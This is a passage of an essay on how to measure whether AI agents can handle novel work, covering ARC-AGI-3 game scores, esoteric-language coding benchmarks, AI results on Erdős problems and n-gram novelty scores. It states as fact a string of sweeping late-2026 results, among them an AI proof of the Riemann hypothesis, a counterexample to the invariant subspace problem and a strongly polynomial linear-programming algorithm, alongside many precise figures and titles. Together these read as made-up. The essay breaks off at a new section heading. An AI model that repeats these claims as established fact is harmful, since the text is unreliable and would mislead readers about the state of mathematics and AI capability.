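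Suppose the agents solve 60% of the public tasks and 45% of the private ones, while the engineers solve 70% and 62%. The engineers' 8-point drop is an estimate of how much harder the private tasks are. The agents' 15-point drop is 7 points larger, and that difference is an estimate of the novelty gap. Running the agents again without the notes would show how much missing context lowers their success rate.

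This assumes that the private tasks are harder for people and agents to the same degree. But an agent may struggle with an outside tax service that an engineer finds easy to use, or read a long file much faster than a person can. The evaluator could avoid this problem by keeping the tasks the same and changing what the model has seen.

For example, two companies could each provide a repository for an experiment with an open model. The evaluator would train a separate copy of the model on each repository, leaving out the fixes that the tests require, and then give both copies tasks from both companies. If each copy does better on the code it trained on, familiarity is the most likely reason, because the tasks, documentation and graders are the same for both.

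Either experiment would need far more tasks than Real-SWE has. With pass rates near 50% and one attempt per task, two separate groups would each need about 400 tasks for a 7-point difference to reach two standard errors. Giving both copies of the model the same tasks several times would reduce that number. Even with enough tasks, training a model briefly on a company's repository might teach it less about that code than years of public code, documentation and forum discussions have taught models about Django.

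## Puzzles, languages and software that agents have rarely met

Fixing bugs is a familiar kind of work for agents, even in a private or disguised repository. To test how agents handle unfamiliar work, researchers need kinds of tasks that developers haven't trained them to do, such as playing a game without instructions or writing in a programming language that almost nobody uses.

The best-known tests of this sort are the ARC-AGI series, which grew out of François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence*. Chollet argued that skill at a task is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer can reach almost any level of skill by giving a system enough built-in knowledge or practice. He proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills, which requires a way to express how much a test differs from what the system has practised.

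### Chollet's generalization difficulty

Take the shortest program that does well enough on the test, and suppose you already have the shortest program that does as well as possible on the training examples. Chollet defines generalization difficulty as the share of the test program that you would still have to specify. In symbols,

GD = H(Sol | TrainSol) / H(Sol)

Here H(Sol) is the length of the shortest program that performs adequately on the test, and H(Sol | TrainSol) is the length of the shortest set of instructions that turns the training solution into such a program. GD is 0 if the training solution already passes the test, and close to 1 if it doesn't help.

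Chollet illustrates the idea with points on a line. The training examples are −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. A very short rule that answers "true" for any number above zero fits both, but it fails on the test point −0.1, which is also labelled true. A program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one labels −0.1 correctly, but is longer. Suppose the test has many such points and this program, at 100 bits, is the shortest that passes. If knowing the short rule saves only 20 of those bits, GD is 80/100, or 0.8.

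A second version of the formula also takes the system's starting state as given. If the system started with a nearest-neighbour routine, calling that routine might take only 10 bits, and GD would fall to 0.1 on the same test. For a language model, the starting state includes everything it learned in training.

The formula also separates novelty from difficulty. A task might need a 10,000-line program, but GD is zero if the same program handles both the training examples and the test.

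Nobody can calculate GD for a real language model. Mathematicians have proved that no general procedure can find the shortest program for every output, and no one knows the shortest program that could maintain Django. Compressing a known program gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one, but the ratio of two upper limits could be higher or lower than the true ratio. The second version also requires knowing how much of the solution is already in the model's weights.

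Test designers therefore use rougher checks. For the newest version of the series, they asked whether one program could solve two of the puzzles and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. If so, the puzzles were probably too similar. This check compares the puzzles only with each other, not with what a model already knows.

### What an ARC-AGI-3 game asks

In the first two versions, ARC-AGI-1 (2019) and ARC-AGI-2 (2025), a few pairs of coloured grids illustrate a hidden rule, and the test taker applies it to another grid. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, replaces these puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and can press a few keys or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to work out the rules by trying things. One game resembles a maze with guards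 and moving patrols. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones.

The score depends on how many actions the agent takes. If a typical successful person completes a level in h actions and the agent takes a actions, the agent earns (h/a)² for that level. An agent that needs twice as many actions as the person earns 25%, and one that needs ten times as many earns 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the score and the last 5/15, so an agent that completes the first three levels in as many actions as the person, but not the last two, scores 6/15, or 40%.

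An agent can therefore make some progress and still score very low. One that finished the first level of every five-level game, using three times as many actions as a person, would score 0.7%. The average person would also score below 100%, although the foundation states that people can solve 100% of the games. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game completed it.

### From under 1% to 100%

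At the launch in March 2026, the best frontier model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's models show how quickly this changed.

| 2026 | Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | GPT-5.4 | 0.2% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the 70.3% figure from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Scores for other developers' models also rose. ARC Prize's *Results* page lists 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 in July and 99.1% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon in November.

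The models may have become better at learning in unfamiliar settings. They may also have been trained on similar games or benefited from better scaffolds. The difference matters to a company with an unusual task, because only the first explanation would make a model better at work that nobody has prepared it for.

### What the scaffold contributes

In the standard setup, a model's reasoning disappears after each action, and only the notes it writes carry over. The adapted setup keeps the hidden reasoning and condenses long histories, but gives no hints about the games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, at medium reasoning effort, the model scored 38.6% in the standard setup and 98.4% in the adapted one. With its reasoning preserved, it scored at least 96.7% at every level of effort.

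GPT-6 Astra could therefore work out the rules of nearly all these games. It lost points in the standard setup largely because it couldn't keep track of what it had worked out. The people in ARC Prize's tests didn't forget their reasoning after every move, so in this respect the adapted setup compares the model with them more fairly. ARC Prize keeps the standard setup because it treats all developers' models alike, and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should be able to rely on its own notes.

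OpenAI had made a similar argument in the summer. The Decoder reported that OpenAI reran GPT-5.6 Sol with the two memory features and claimed a higher score than Claude Opus 5's. OpenAI may have used the easier public games, since the 55 games behind ARC Prize's official scores are unpublished.

The standard setup has also changed slightly. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, from about June, links to a reworded prompt that invites models to carry notes forward. But Opus 4.8 scored 1.5% and GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8% in July, so the wording is unlikely to explain much of the later rise. The rise from under 1% to 70% came mostly from better models, and preserved reasoning accounts for the last 30 to 37 points in the table.

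Before the launch, researchers designed some scaffolds specifically for three public games. One, from Duke University, let the model run Python code on the history of a game. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0.0% on another. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that such scaffolds don't carry over to unseen games, and that models can already read the grids well enough. The second conclusion is less secure, because the Python code may have helped the model read the grids. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) argues that perception, not planning, determines how well agents do on these games. If so, part of the rise in scores since March could come from agents reading grids more accurately.

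### Practice or better learning

The 55 games are unpublished, so a model can't reproduce their solutions from public text. ARC Prize has to send the games to developers' servers to test their models, which creates a small risk of leakage. A developer could also train a model on thousands of similar games without seeing the real ones.

ARC Prize believes something like this happened with the earlier puzzles, whether or not developers intended it. A model can generate new grid puzzles, solve them, check the answers automatically and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of these, few test puzzles differ much from ones it has trained on. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)". These are the standard ARC colour codes, but the prompt contained only numbers and didn't mention ARC. The model had clearly been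 trained on a lot of ARC data, though this alone doesn't show how much that training raised its score.

Success on the grid puzzles also didn't carry over reliably to the games. GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 but 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. In the autumn, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small had similar scores on ARC-AGI-2 (83.9% and 81.7%) but scored 72.4% and 2.6% on ARC-AGI-3. If ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to work out new rules, one would expect a smaller gap. But the games also demand more memory and exploration, so these figures don't prove that Sonnet had practised on similar games.

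GPT-6 Astra's efficiency is just as hard to interpret. In the adapted setup at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. It may learn faster than people do, or it may have needed fewer actions because it had already practiced on similar games. Chollet's definition of intelligence divides what a system achieves by its prior knowledge plus its experience with the task. The ARC-AGI-3 score accounts for experience, measured in actions, but not prior knowledge. Practice on similar games would therefore raise the score without making the model more intelligent in Chollet's sense.

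The cost data are mainly evidence against brute force. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% for $48,090 at medium effort and 62.7% for $26,098 at maximum effort, so the more expensive run scored lower. Trying moves at random would have lowered the score. The data don't rule out that the model recognised the type of game, since that would also let it finish quickly and cheaply. The 99.9% run cost less, at $18,817, but that is still about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid people roughly $13 per attempted game plus $5 for each one they completed.

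The best evidence of learning comes from what the model did during a game. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in a scaffold that let it write code. In the maze game, the model first wrote a program to find its way, added rules for combat, then modelled the patrols and checked its predictions against what happened. It must have learned those details during play, though it may have learned the general approach from earlier practice.

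Another 55 games are private and reserved for a competition in which systems run without a network connection, so models available only over the internet can't enter. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* reports that an offline system scored 16.53% on the private competition games. Outside researchers can use only the 25 public games, as *Schema* (2026) does.

Evaluators could better separate practice from learning by hiding the rules in a different kind of task. For example, they could invent a small accounting program with unlabelled buttons, keep it secret until the test, and give it to both GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra with the same memory features. If Astra leads by as much as it did on the games, it has probably become better at learning. If its lead mostly disappears, practice on grid games is the likelier explanation.

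### Ordinary problems in obscure languages

Another approach is to keep the problem familiar and change the language. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) poses 80 short programming problems in Python, JavaScript and five "esoteric" languages. Brainfuck, for example, has only eight commands, which mostly move along a row of memory cells and change their values. In Whitespace, only spaces, tabs and line breaks have meaning. GitHub lists 684,596 repositories tagged Python, 2,028 tagged Brainfuck and 125 tagged Whitespace. Hardly anyone uses the esoteric languages at work, so AI developers have little commercial reason to train models on them.

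The best models solved all 80 problems in Python and JavaScript. GPT-5.4 got the highest score in any esoteric language, 11.2% in Befunge-98, where instructions run in several directions across a grid. It had language documentation in the prompt and up to five attempts, with error messages after each. Adding three solved examples to the prompt raised scores by only 0.8 points on average.

Results changed when models could work as agents. *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) reused the problems in four of the languages. The agents could edit files, run programs any number of times and submit up to three answers per problem.

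| Agent | Whitespace | Brainfuck | Average of four languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, extra-high reasoning | 100.0% | 98.8% | 99.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100.0% | 80.0% | 86.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100.0% | 15.0% | 66.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 88.8% | 6.3% | 32.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81.3% | 5.0% | 24.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 31.3% | 5.0% | 11.3% |

The two best agents often wrote Python programs that generated Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves. On one problem, Opus 4.6 first submitted 1,884 bytes of handwritten Brainfuck, which failed. It then wrote a Python generator whose 24,500-byte output passed every test. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus 4.6 fell from 64 solved Brainfuck problems to 27, and GPT-5.4 from 79 to 29. Both agents still found it hard to write directly in the unfamiliar language, and their higher scores depended on doing most of the work in Python.

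These agents' scores are much closer together on familiar work. All six score between 73% and 80% on SWE-bench Verified, and Kimi K2.5 is within three points of Opus 4.6. A company choosing an agent for a private configuration language would learn little from those scores.

Novelty explains only part of the 89-point difference between Python and Befunge-98, because the esoteric languages are also awkward by design. Brainfuck has about 16 times as many tagged repositories as Whitespace, yet every agent did at least as well in Whitespace, and Haiku 4.5 scored 81.3% there and 5.0% in Brainfuck. Repository counts are only a rough measure of exposure, but much of the difficulty in Brainfuck seems to come from the language itself. Testing programmers who know Brainfuck well would show how much.

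GPT-5.4 also scored 0.2% on ARC-AGI-3. It could solve nearly all the esoteric-language problems because it knew the goal, could test its code freely and could translate the work into something familiar. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, it had no stated goal and no tools, and every extra move lowered its score. A single pass rate for "new kinds of task" would hide this difference, since an agent's success depends partly on whether it can turn a new task into a familiar one.

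### Specialist software and the problem of vision

Professional software is closer to the work that companies want agents to do. *Running the Gauntlet* (Vysotskyi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces GauntletBench, which has 20 tasks in each of five web applications that agent benchmarks rarely cover: a video editor, a workflow builder, a 3D modeller, a flight analyser and a circuit designer. The best agent completed 19.1% of the tasks, while non-expert humans completed over 80%.

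The human result suggests that the tasks are fair and don't require professional training. But the makers chose tasks that depend heavily on vision, specifically on following changes over time, understanding graphics and reasoning about three-dimensional shapes. An agent that can't tell which of two objects is in front will fail in the 3D modeller even if it knows the menus well.

Models also trail people on visual tasks that don't involve specialist software. In *MindTopo* (2026), a test of spatial relations such as how shapes connect, people averaged 94.2% on reasoning tasks and 99.9% on planning tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model, scored 76.3% and 81.9%. People attempted only the easier level, so the gap may be smaller if the model's averages include harder problems. The agents tested on GauntletBench may have had weaker vision than GPT-6 Astra, which came out later. Vision could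 plausibly explain a large part of the 60-point gap on GauntletBench, but the two tests are too different to show how much.

Other computer-use benchmarks don't show whether agents fail because of unfamiliar software, poor vision or the length of the tasks. *Workflow-GYM* has 300 long tasks in more than 50 specialist programs, and the best models complete about 30%. OSWorld 2.0 combines websites and professional desktop applications, and nearly 70% of its tasks take people over an hour. Claude Opus 5 completes 44.3% of all the tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *OSWorld 2.0* leaderboard.

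An evaluator could separate the effects of vision and novelty by testing the same agent under several conditions. Suppose it completes 20% of the tasks in an unfamiliar video editor. When the editor also supplies an exact text description of every frame and button, the agent completes 55%. An otherwise identical agent that has practised on unrelated tasks in the editor completes 30% without the descriptions. Better visual information would then add 35 percentage points and familiarity would add 10. This comparison is valid only if the descriptions don't give away the solution. The combined gain may also differ from the sum of the two, because an agent that can't see the timeline may learn less from practice.

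### How a kind of task stops being new

Agents may soon become familiar with this software. *Gym-Anything* (Aggarwal, Neubig and Welleck) describes a system in which AI agents turn ordinary software into environments for training and testing other agents. It covers over 200 applications and 10,000 tasks. A developer could use the same approach to give a model thousands of hours of practice in video editors and circuit-design software. The model's scores on GauntletBench might then rise sharply even if it were no better at learning software it had never used.

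Agents can sometimes do better in an unfamiliar language without more training. Sharma and colleagues gave weaker agents a small library of Python code for building Brainfuck programs, which included no solved problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from solving 12 problems to solving 64, the same as Opus 4.6. Written advice about the strategy had left it at 12. If a company supplies similar helper code for its private configuration language, the agent can do much of the work in Python, though the language itself may still be new to the model.

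A benchmark of unfamiliar tasks can give developers a reason to train models for those tasks. Sharma and Chopra chose languages with little commercial value to avoid this, but a widely reported score is still valuable to developers. A task can therefore be called new only as of a particular date and for a particular model. ARC-AGI-3's makers released a public preview in July 2025, so only models that finished training before then are certain not to have trained on copies of its games. For later models, evaluators would need to know what the developer had trained on.

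*ARC-AGI-3* predicts that developers will first automate new areas where they can collect enough knowledge, check results automatically and expect a return on the investment. Moving a billing system to another country's tax rules might be new to an agent today, but a developer could generate thousands of practice versions with tests. In the first section's worked example, 40% of a job's tasks were novel, and the agent solved 80% of familiar tasks and 40% of novel ones, or 64% overall. If training makes half of those novel tasks familiar, only 20% of the job's tasks remain novel and the overall rate rises to 72%, though the agent still solves only 40% of the remaining novel tasks.

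## Open mathematical problems as a test of new work

Developers can make almost any kind of task familiar to a model by training it on practice versions, but they can't train it on a proof that nobody has written. An open mathematical problem therefore seems an ideal test of whether AI can do something new.

This test works only if the problem really is open. A solution can sit in an old paper for decades without anyone connecting it to the problem, and a model trained on that paper may then seem to have solved an open problem. Solving a problem that is open also may not take a new idea. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) points out that solutions to open problems often combine existing techniques, and that even a famous problem may need only a small, overlooked change to a known method. Of the four levels of novelty, an open problem therefore guarantees only a new instance.

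### What "open" means on the Erdős list

Much of the evidence comes from questions posed by Paul Erdős, a 20th-century mathematician who left thousands of them in papers and letters. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester began collecting them on a website in 2023. By August 2026, the site listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*.

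The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke explain in their part of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) that "open" on Bloom's site roughly means that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a published solution and found none.

Sawhney used to look for such solutions by hand. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* recounts that he asked ChatGPT about one problem and it gave him a reference. He and Sellke, who was working for OpenAI, then used it to find lost solutions to nine more. In October 2025, OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten problems on the open list. All ten solutions were already in the literature, although the announcement could easily be taken to mean that GPT-5 had devised them.

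People using AI made similar mistakes in good faith. On Christmas morning 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI-generated proof for Erdős problem 333. He believed it was the first time a language model had resolved an Erdős problem on its own. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the question in a 1977 paper.

### Seven hundred problems and four new answers

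Google DeepMind ran a more systematic test that December, described in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026). An agent called Aletheia attempted all 700 problems that Bloom's site then listed as open. Aletheia writes proofs in ordinary mathematical language and checks them with a built-in verifier. The verifier passed 212 answers as possibly correct.

A team of mathematicians, most of whom weren't specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27 candidates. Specialists then examined them closely and consulted outside experts when they weren't sure whether an answer was new.

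| Outcome | Problems |
|---|---|
| No answer that passed Aletheia's verifier | 488 |
| Answer too ambiguous to grade | 12 |
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 |
| Correct, with a solution already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

For five of the nine known solutions, Aletheia pointed to the published work. For the other four, it wrote its own solution and people later found an earlier one. Feng and colleagues read Aletheia's reasoning on those four and saw no sign that it had taken the published solution directly. But the model could have absorbed the idea in training and reproduced it without credit, which they call "subconscious plagiarism".

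Searching for earlier solutions took longer than checking the proofs. At one point the team counted nine new answers, but the number fell to four as team members and outside experts found earlier work. None of those changes came from a mathematical error. One solution had already appeared as an offhand remark in a 1981 paper whose authors seemed unaware that it answered Erdős's question. Another problem was a variant of one from China's 2012 selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that four is therefore an upper limit.

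An evaluator who trusted the "open" label would have counted 13 new answers, but only four were new. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 out of 700 as a success rate, because the 13 include published solutions that the agent only located and nobody has confirmed that all 700 problems were open. The four new answers give a rate of about 0.6%, and two of them settle only part of a problem.

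The team's experts judged that none of the new answers would justify a research paper on its own, and that some were at the level of student exercises. Feng and colleagues conclude that these problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult. The nine known solutions are also hard to interpret, because forgotten solutions tend to be easy ones, and an agent might do well on those problems even if it had never seen the answers.

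### Later counts

Other AI users had more success over the following months. Scientific American, as quoted by Human Progress, reported that AI tools had helped reclassify about 100 Erdős problems as solved since October. The tools mostly helped by searching the literature, but in at least two cases a model had produced an original proof with little human input.

In May 2026, another Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of the 353 open Erdős problems that people had already translated into Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Adamczewski and Bloom looked more closely and found that the nine were separate statements drawn from seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. For one of the others, the agent had settled only a variant of the question.

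Adamczewski and Bloom then built a test that avoids most of these difficulties. Bloom chose 68 conjectures that he considered among the hardest and most interesting still open, each of which would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person solved it. Many mathematicians had worked on most of them in recent decades, so a forgotten solution is much less likely than for problems on the full list. An agent had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean within 72 hours and $300 of computing costs. It had no internet access and could consult only a stored collection of papers from 2022 and earlier.

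A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures. The other four models, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, resolved none. In further attempts, some with bigger budgets, GPT-6 Astra resolved three more. The attempts cost over $220,000 in total, or about $44,000 per resolved conjecture. The researchers ran between two and five attempts on each of 56 of the 63 conjectures left unresolved.

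The repeated attempts also give some evidence that GPT-6 Astra was not recalling a lost proof, since a model that remembered one would be more likely to repeat it. One of the problems is to find how many different prime numbers must divide the sums of pairs from a set of n whole numbers. Erdős and Turán had proved that this number grows at least as fast as log n. GPT-6 Astra solved the problem in all four attempts, using three distinct arguments, which showed that the number grows at least as fast as n^(1/8), n^(1/3) and n^(1/2) respectively.

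The low scores may understate the models' mathematical ability, because an agent can find a correct argument and still fail to express it in Lean. The scores also became outdated quickly. One of the 68 problems was the sunflower conjecture, a proposed limit on how large a collection of sets can be without containing a particular pattern. None of the five models settled it in the September test. Kalai (2026) reports in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* that OpenAI released a proof on 24 November.

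### Famous problems with no answer to find

The sunflower proof was one of several major results that month. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) lists a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a central conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, found the proof while working with Claude.

OpenAI's November results also included a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. A polytope is a flat-sided shape in any number of dimensions, and its diameter is the smallest number of edges that is always enough to travel between any two of its corners. The conjecture was that the diameter is always at most some fixed polynomial in the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model proved that in some families of polytopes the diameter grows faster than any such polynomial.

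An answer to this question was very unlikely to be in the literature already. In 2010, Kalai led an online collaboration of mathematicians who tried to prove or disprove the conjecture. In July 2026, Black and Xue were still studying a related question in the hope of learning more about the conjecture (*Any Proof of Polynomial Hirsch Must be Completely Incoherent*, 2026). Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that specialists disagreed about the answer and most would not have bet on either side. A model therefore couldn't have reached the right answer by repeating an expert consensus.

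The second optimization result concerns linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity such as cost under a set of linear limits. Mathematicians have long had algorithms that solve these problems in a reasonable number of steps, but that number could grow with the number of digits in the input. They had been looking for a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, in which the number of arithmetic steps depends only on the number of variables and limits, and OpenAI's model found one.

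In December, an internal Claude model settled the invariant subspace problem by constructing a counterexample. The problem was whether every bounded linear operator on a Hilbert space maps some smaller, nonzero closed subspace into itself. Hilbert spaces extend ordinary geometry to infinitely many dimensions, and a bounded linear operator is a well-behaved rule for transforming the points of such a space.

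The claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem is new only if it applies to a Hilbert space. Mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class that includes Hilbert spaces, so a proof that only covered some other Banach space would have repeated a known result. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) confirmed that the Lean statement is about Hilbert spaces and that three separate proof checkers accept the proof.

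These results refute the claim that AI can solve only problems whose answers it has seen. A model might still have picked up hints from someone's unpublished ideas. Liu reports that researchers raised this possibility about some of the ten results OpenAI released in August, and a search of published papers can't rule it out. But such hints would have to explain a long series of results in different fields, and a hint is usually much less than a complete proof.

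### How new the ideas are

Mathematicians have had little time to study the November and December proofs. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, for example, consists of about 17 million lines of Lean and a short explanatory note. Mathematicians know much more about OpenAI's May disproof of the unit distance conjecture.

In 1946, Erdős asked how many pairs of n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that this maximum grows only slightly faster than n, so that for large enough n it is below n^1.01, n^1.001 and so on. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by showing that, for some fixed exponent above 1, there are arbitrarily large sets of n points with more unit-distance pairs than n raised to that exponent.

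The model built these sets from number fields, which extend the fractions by adding solutions of equations. It also used an argument that dates back to Golod and Shafarevich's work in the 1960s. These tools were well known in algebraic number theory, but according to Quanta Magazine, nobody had successfully applied ideas from that field to this problem. Most mathematicians believed the conjecture was true, so few people were looking for such a construction.

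Nine mathematicians checked the proof and explained it in a companion paper. One of them, Tim Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, "without any hesitation". The proof combined old components in a new way. Four mathematicians, including Bloom, soon built on it, using related techniques to disprove a version of another of Erdős's conjectures.

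An open problem can also have a much simpler solution than anyone expected, as with GPT-6 Astra's proof of the Erdős–Sós conjecture. A graph is a set of points with lines, called edges, joining some of them, and a tree is a connected graph with no loops. In 1962, Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured that any graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges contains every tree with k points. Mathematicians had proved many special cases, but not the full conjecture.

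Bloom describes the proof as "surprisingly short and elegant". Write the graph's n points in some order, choose any position after the first, and check whether an edge joins the first point to the point in that position. If the graph has m edges, then across all orders and positions the answer is yes exactly 2m(n − 1)! times. A step-by-step argument shows that if the graph doesn't contain the tree, the answer can be yes at most (k − 2)n! times. Therefore

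2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!

and dividing both sides by 2(n − 1)! gives m ≤ (k − 2)n/2. A graph with more edges than that must contain the tree.

Counting the same thing in two ways is a standard technique, and the clever part is choosing what to count. Whether that choice is a new idea is partly a matter of taste. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that experts need time to tell an important new idea from a rearrangement of existing work. For now, mathematicians can be more confident that AI produces new answers than about how often those answers contain new ideas.

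### Missing failures and undisclosed help

A list of solved problems doesn't show how often an agent succeeds, which a company would want to know before relying on it for new work. Adamczewski and Bloom cite a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, who observes that "successes are announced and failures are not." He adds that developers often don't disclose how many attempts they made, what the attempts cost or how much mathematicians guided the model. *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI has not disclosed the computing time, the prompt or the amount of human steering for the Hirsch disproof.

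OpenAI came closer to giving a success rate in October, when it released 722 manuscripts from an internal model. It said it had tried about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups. It also said most of the results came from a single prompt to a single agent (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*). Human guidance therefore probably doesn't explain most of them.

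Dividing 372 by 4,000 gives about 9%, but that isn't a reliable success rate. A group may cover several problems, and a result may settle only part of one. Liu notes that about half the manuscripts were unverified at release, and that within days OpenAI withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen. The problems also differed from Bloom's 68, so we can't conclude from the 9% that the internal model was three times as good as GPT-6 Astra.

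Many of these models were also unavailable to the public when they produced their results. The best model solved two of Bloom's 68 problems, and the other four solved none. A company can't assume that the agent it buys is as capable as a developer's internal one.

Even a complete success rate wouldn't measure the novelty gap, because open problems are usually harder than solved ones. *First Proof*, a project by a group of research mathematicians, partly addresses this. In February 2026, the group released ten small results that its members had proved in their own research but never published, so the answers weren't in the literature. The group still knew that each problem had a solution and roughly how hard it was. An internal OpenAI model solved about five, and Aletheia solved six. A later round had ten new problems, and on seven of them at least one of four AI systems received a passing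 grade.

To estimate the novelty gap, the same mathematicians could choose published results that they found as hard to prove as their unpublished ones and give both sets to the same agent. They would need many more than ten of each, and they would have to check that none of the unpublished results followed easily from published work. This check is difficult even for a carefully reviewed collection. *OpenFrontiers* (2026) removed one of its open problems after finding that the literature already contained the answer.

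### Work without a proof checker

Unlike most work, a mathematical proof can also be checked by a computer, once someone has stated the problem in Lean. An agent can therefore try hundreds of approaches and discard every failure without a person reading them. In Adamczewski and Bloom's extra attempts, GPT-6 Astra proved the Erdős–Sós conjecture in only one of three tries, but one was enough because the checker could identify the correct proof.

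There is no equivalent check for an agent that moves a billing system to another country's tax rules. Engineers can test whether the system charges the expected tax on sample invoices, but someone has to work out the expected tax first, and the samples may miss an unusual case. If the agent produces three versions and only one is right, a person has to find out which, so the agent's success rate matters much more than in mathematics.

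Even a perfect proof checker can't verify that the agent has answered the intended question. In Feng and colleagues' study, 50 of the 63 technically correct answers, or 79%, solved a problem that Erdős hadn't meant to ask. The causes included ambiguous definitions and mistakes in the written statements, which the mathematicians sometimes needed considerable effort to diagnose. A manager's request to "support the new tax rules" is far easier to misunderstand than a conjecture.

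## Scoring how new a task is

Feng and colleagues needed specialists and a long literature search to decide which of Aletheia's correct Erdős answers were new. An evaluator with thousands of tasks can't do that for each one, and nobody can compute Chollet's generalization difficulty for a real model. Researchers have therefore tried easier ways to score a task's novelty. A useful score would identify tasks that agents are likely to fail because the tasks are new, rather than because they are hard.

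### Searching for the wording

The simplest score compares a task's wording with a large collection of text, called a corpus. An n-gram here is a sequence of n consecutive words, and n-gram novelty is the share of a text's n-grams that don't occur in the corpus:

n-gram novelty = (n-grams absent from the corpus) / (all n-grams in the text)

Suppose the corpus contains only one sentence, about the Django bug: "The username check accepts names ending in a line break." A report from the billing system reads: "The invoice check accepts numbers ending in a line break." The report's ten words form eight 3-grams. Three of them ("ending in a", "in a line" and "a line break") also occur in the corpus. The other five don't, so the report's novelty is 5/8, or 62.5%.

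Suppose someone reports the original Django bug in different words: "Usernames with a trailing newline pass validation." None of the new report's five 3-grams occurs in the corpus, so its novelty is 100%. A known bug described in new words thus gets a higher novelty score than a bug in a system the model has never seen. Rewording affects agents' performance much less than it affects this score. When Chen and colleagues reworded the issues in SWE-bench Verified, pass rates barely changed.

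The result also depends on n. Most two-word sequences occur somewhere in a large corpus, while most twenty-word sequences don't, so the same task can look familiar at one length and new at another. In code, renaming one variable changes every n-gram that contains it. Long passages rarely match word for word by chance, so a low novelty score for long sequences is still useful evidence that the problem was in the model's training data, but a high score is little evidence that it wasn't.

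### When the training data is open

An evaluator learns most from a search when the corpus is the model's own training data, which the Allen Institute for AI publishes for its OLMo models. The search tool infini-gram can count how often a word sequence of any length occurs in a corpus of trillions of tokens. OLMoTrace uses this kind of search to find passages in an OLMo model's answer that occur word for word in the model's training data, and shows the documents that contain them.

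An evaluator could search for benchmark solutions in the same way, then compare the model's pass rates on tasks with and without a match. This would replace guesses about exposure with counts, although the search would miss solutions worded differently.

In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022), Razeghi, Logan and colleagues counted how often numbers appeared in the publicly available training data of GPT-J, an early open model, and related models. They then gave the models arithmetic problems. In some tests, accuracy was over 70 percentage points higher on the most frequent tenth of numbers than on the least frequent tenth.

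Arithmetic suits this kind of study because the method stays the same while the numbers change. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so some of the gap may come from difficulty. Current models are also far better at arithmetic than GPT-J was.

### Public copies of SWE-Bench Pro fixes

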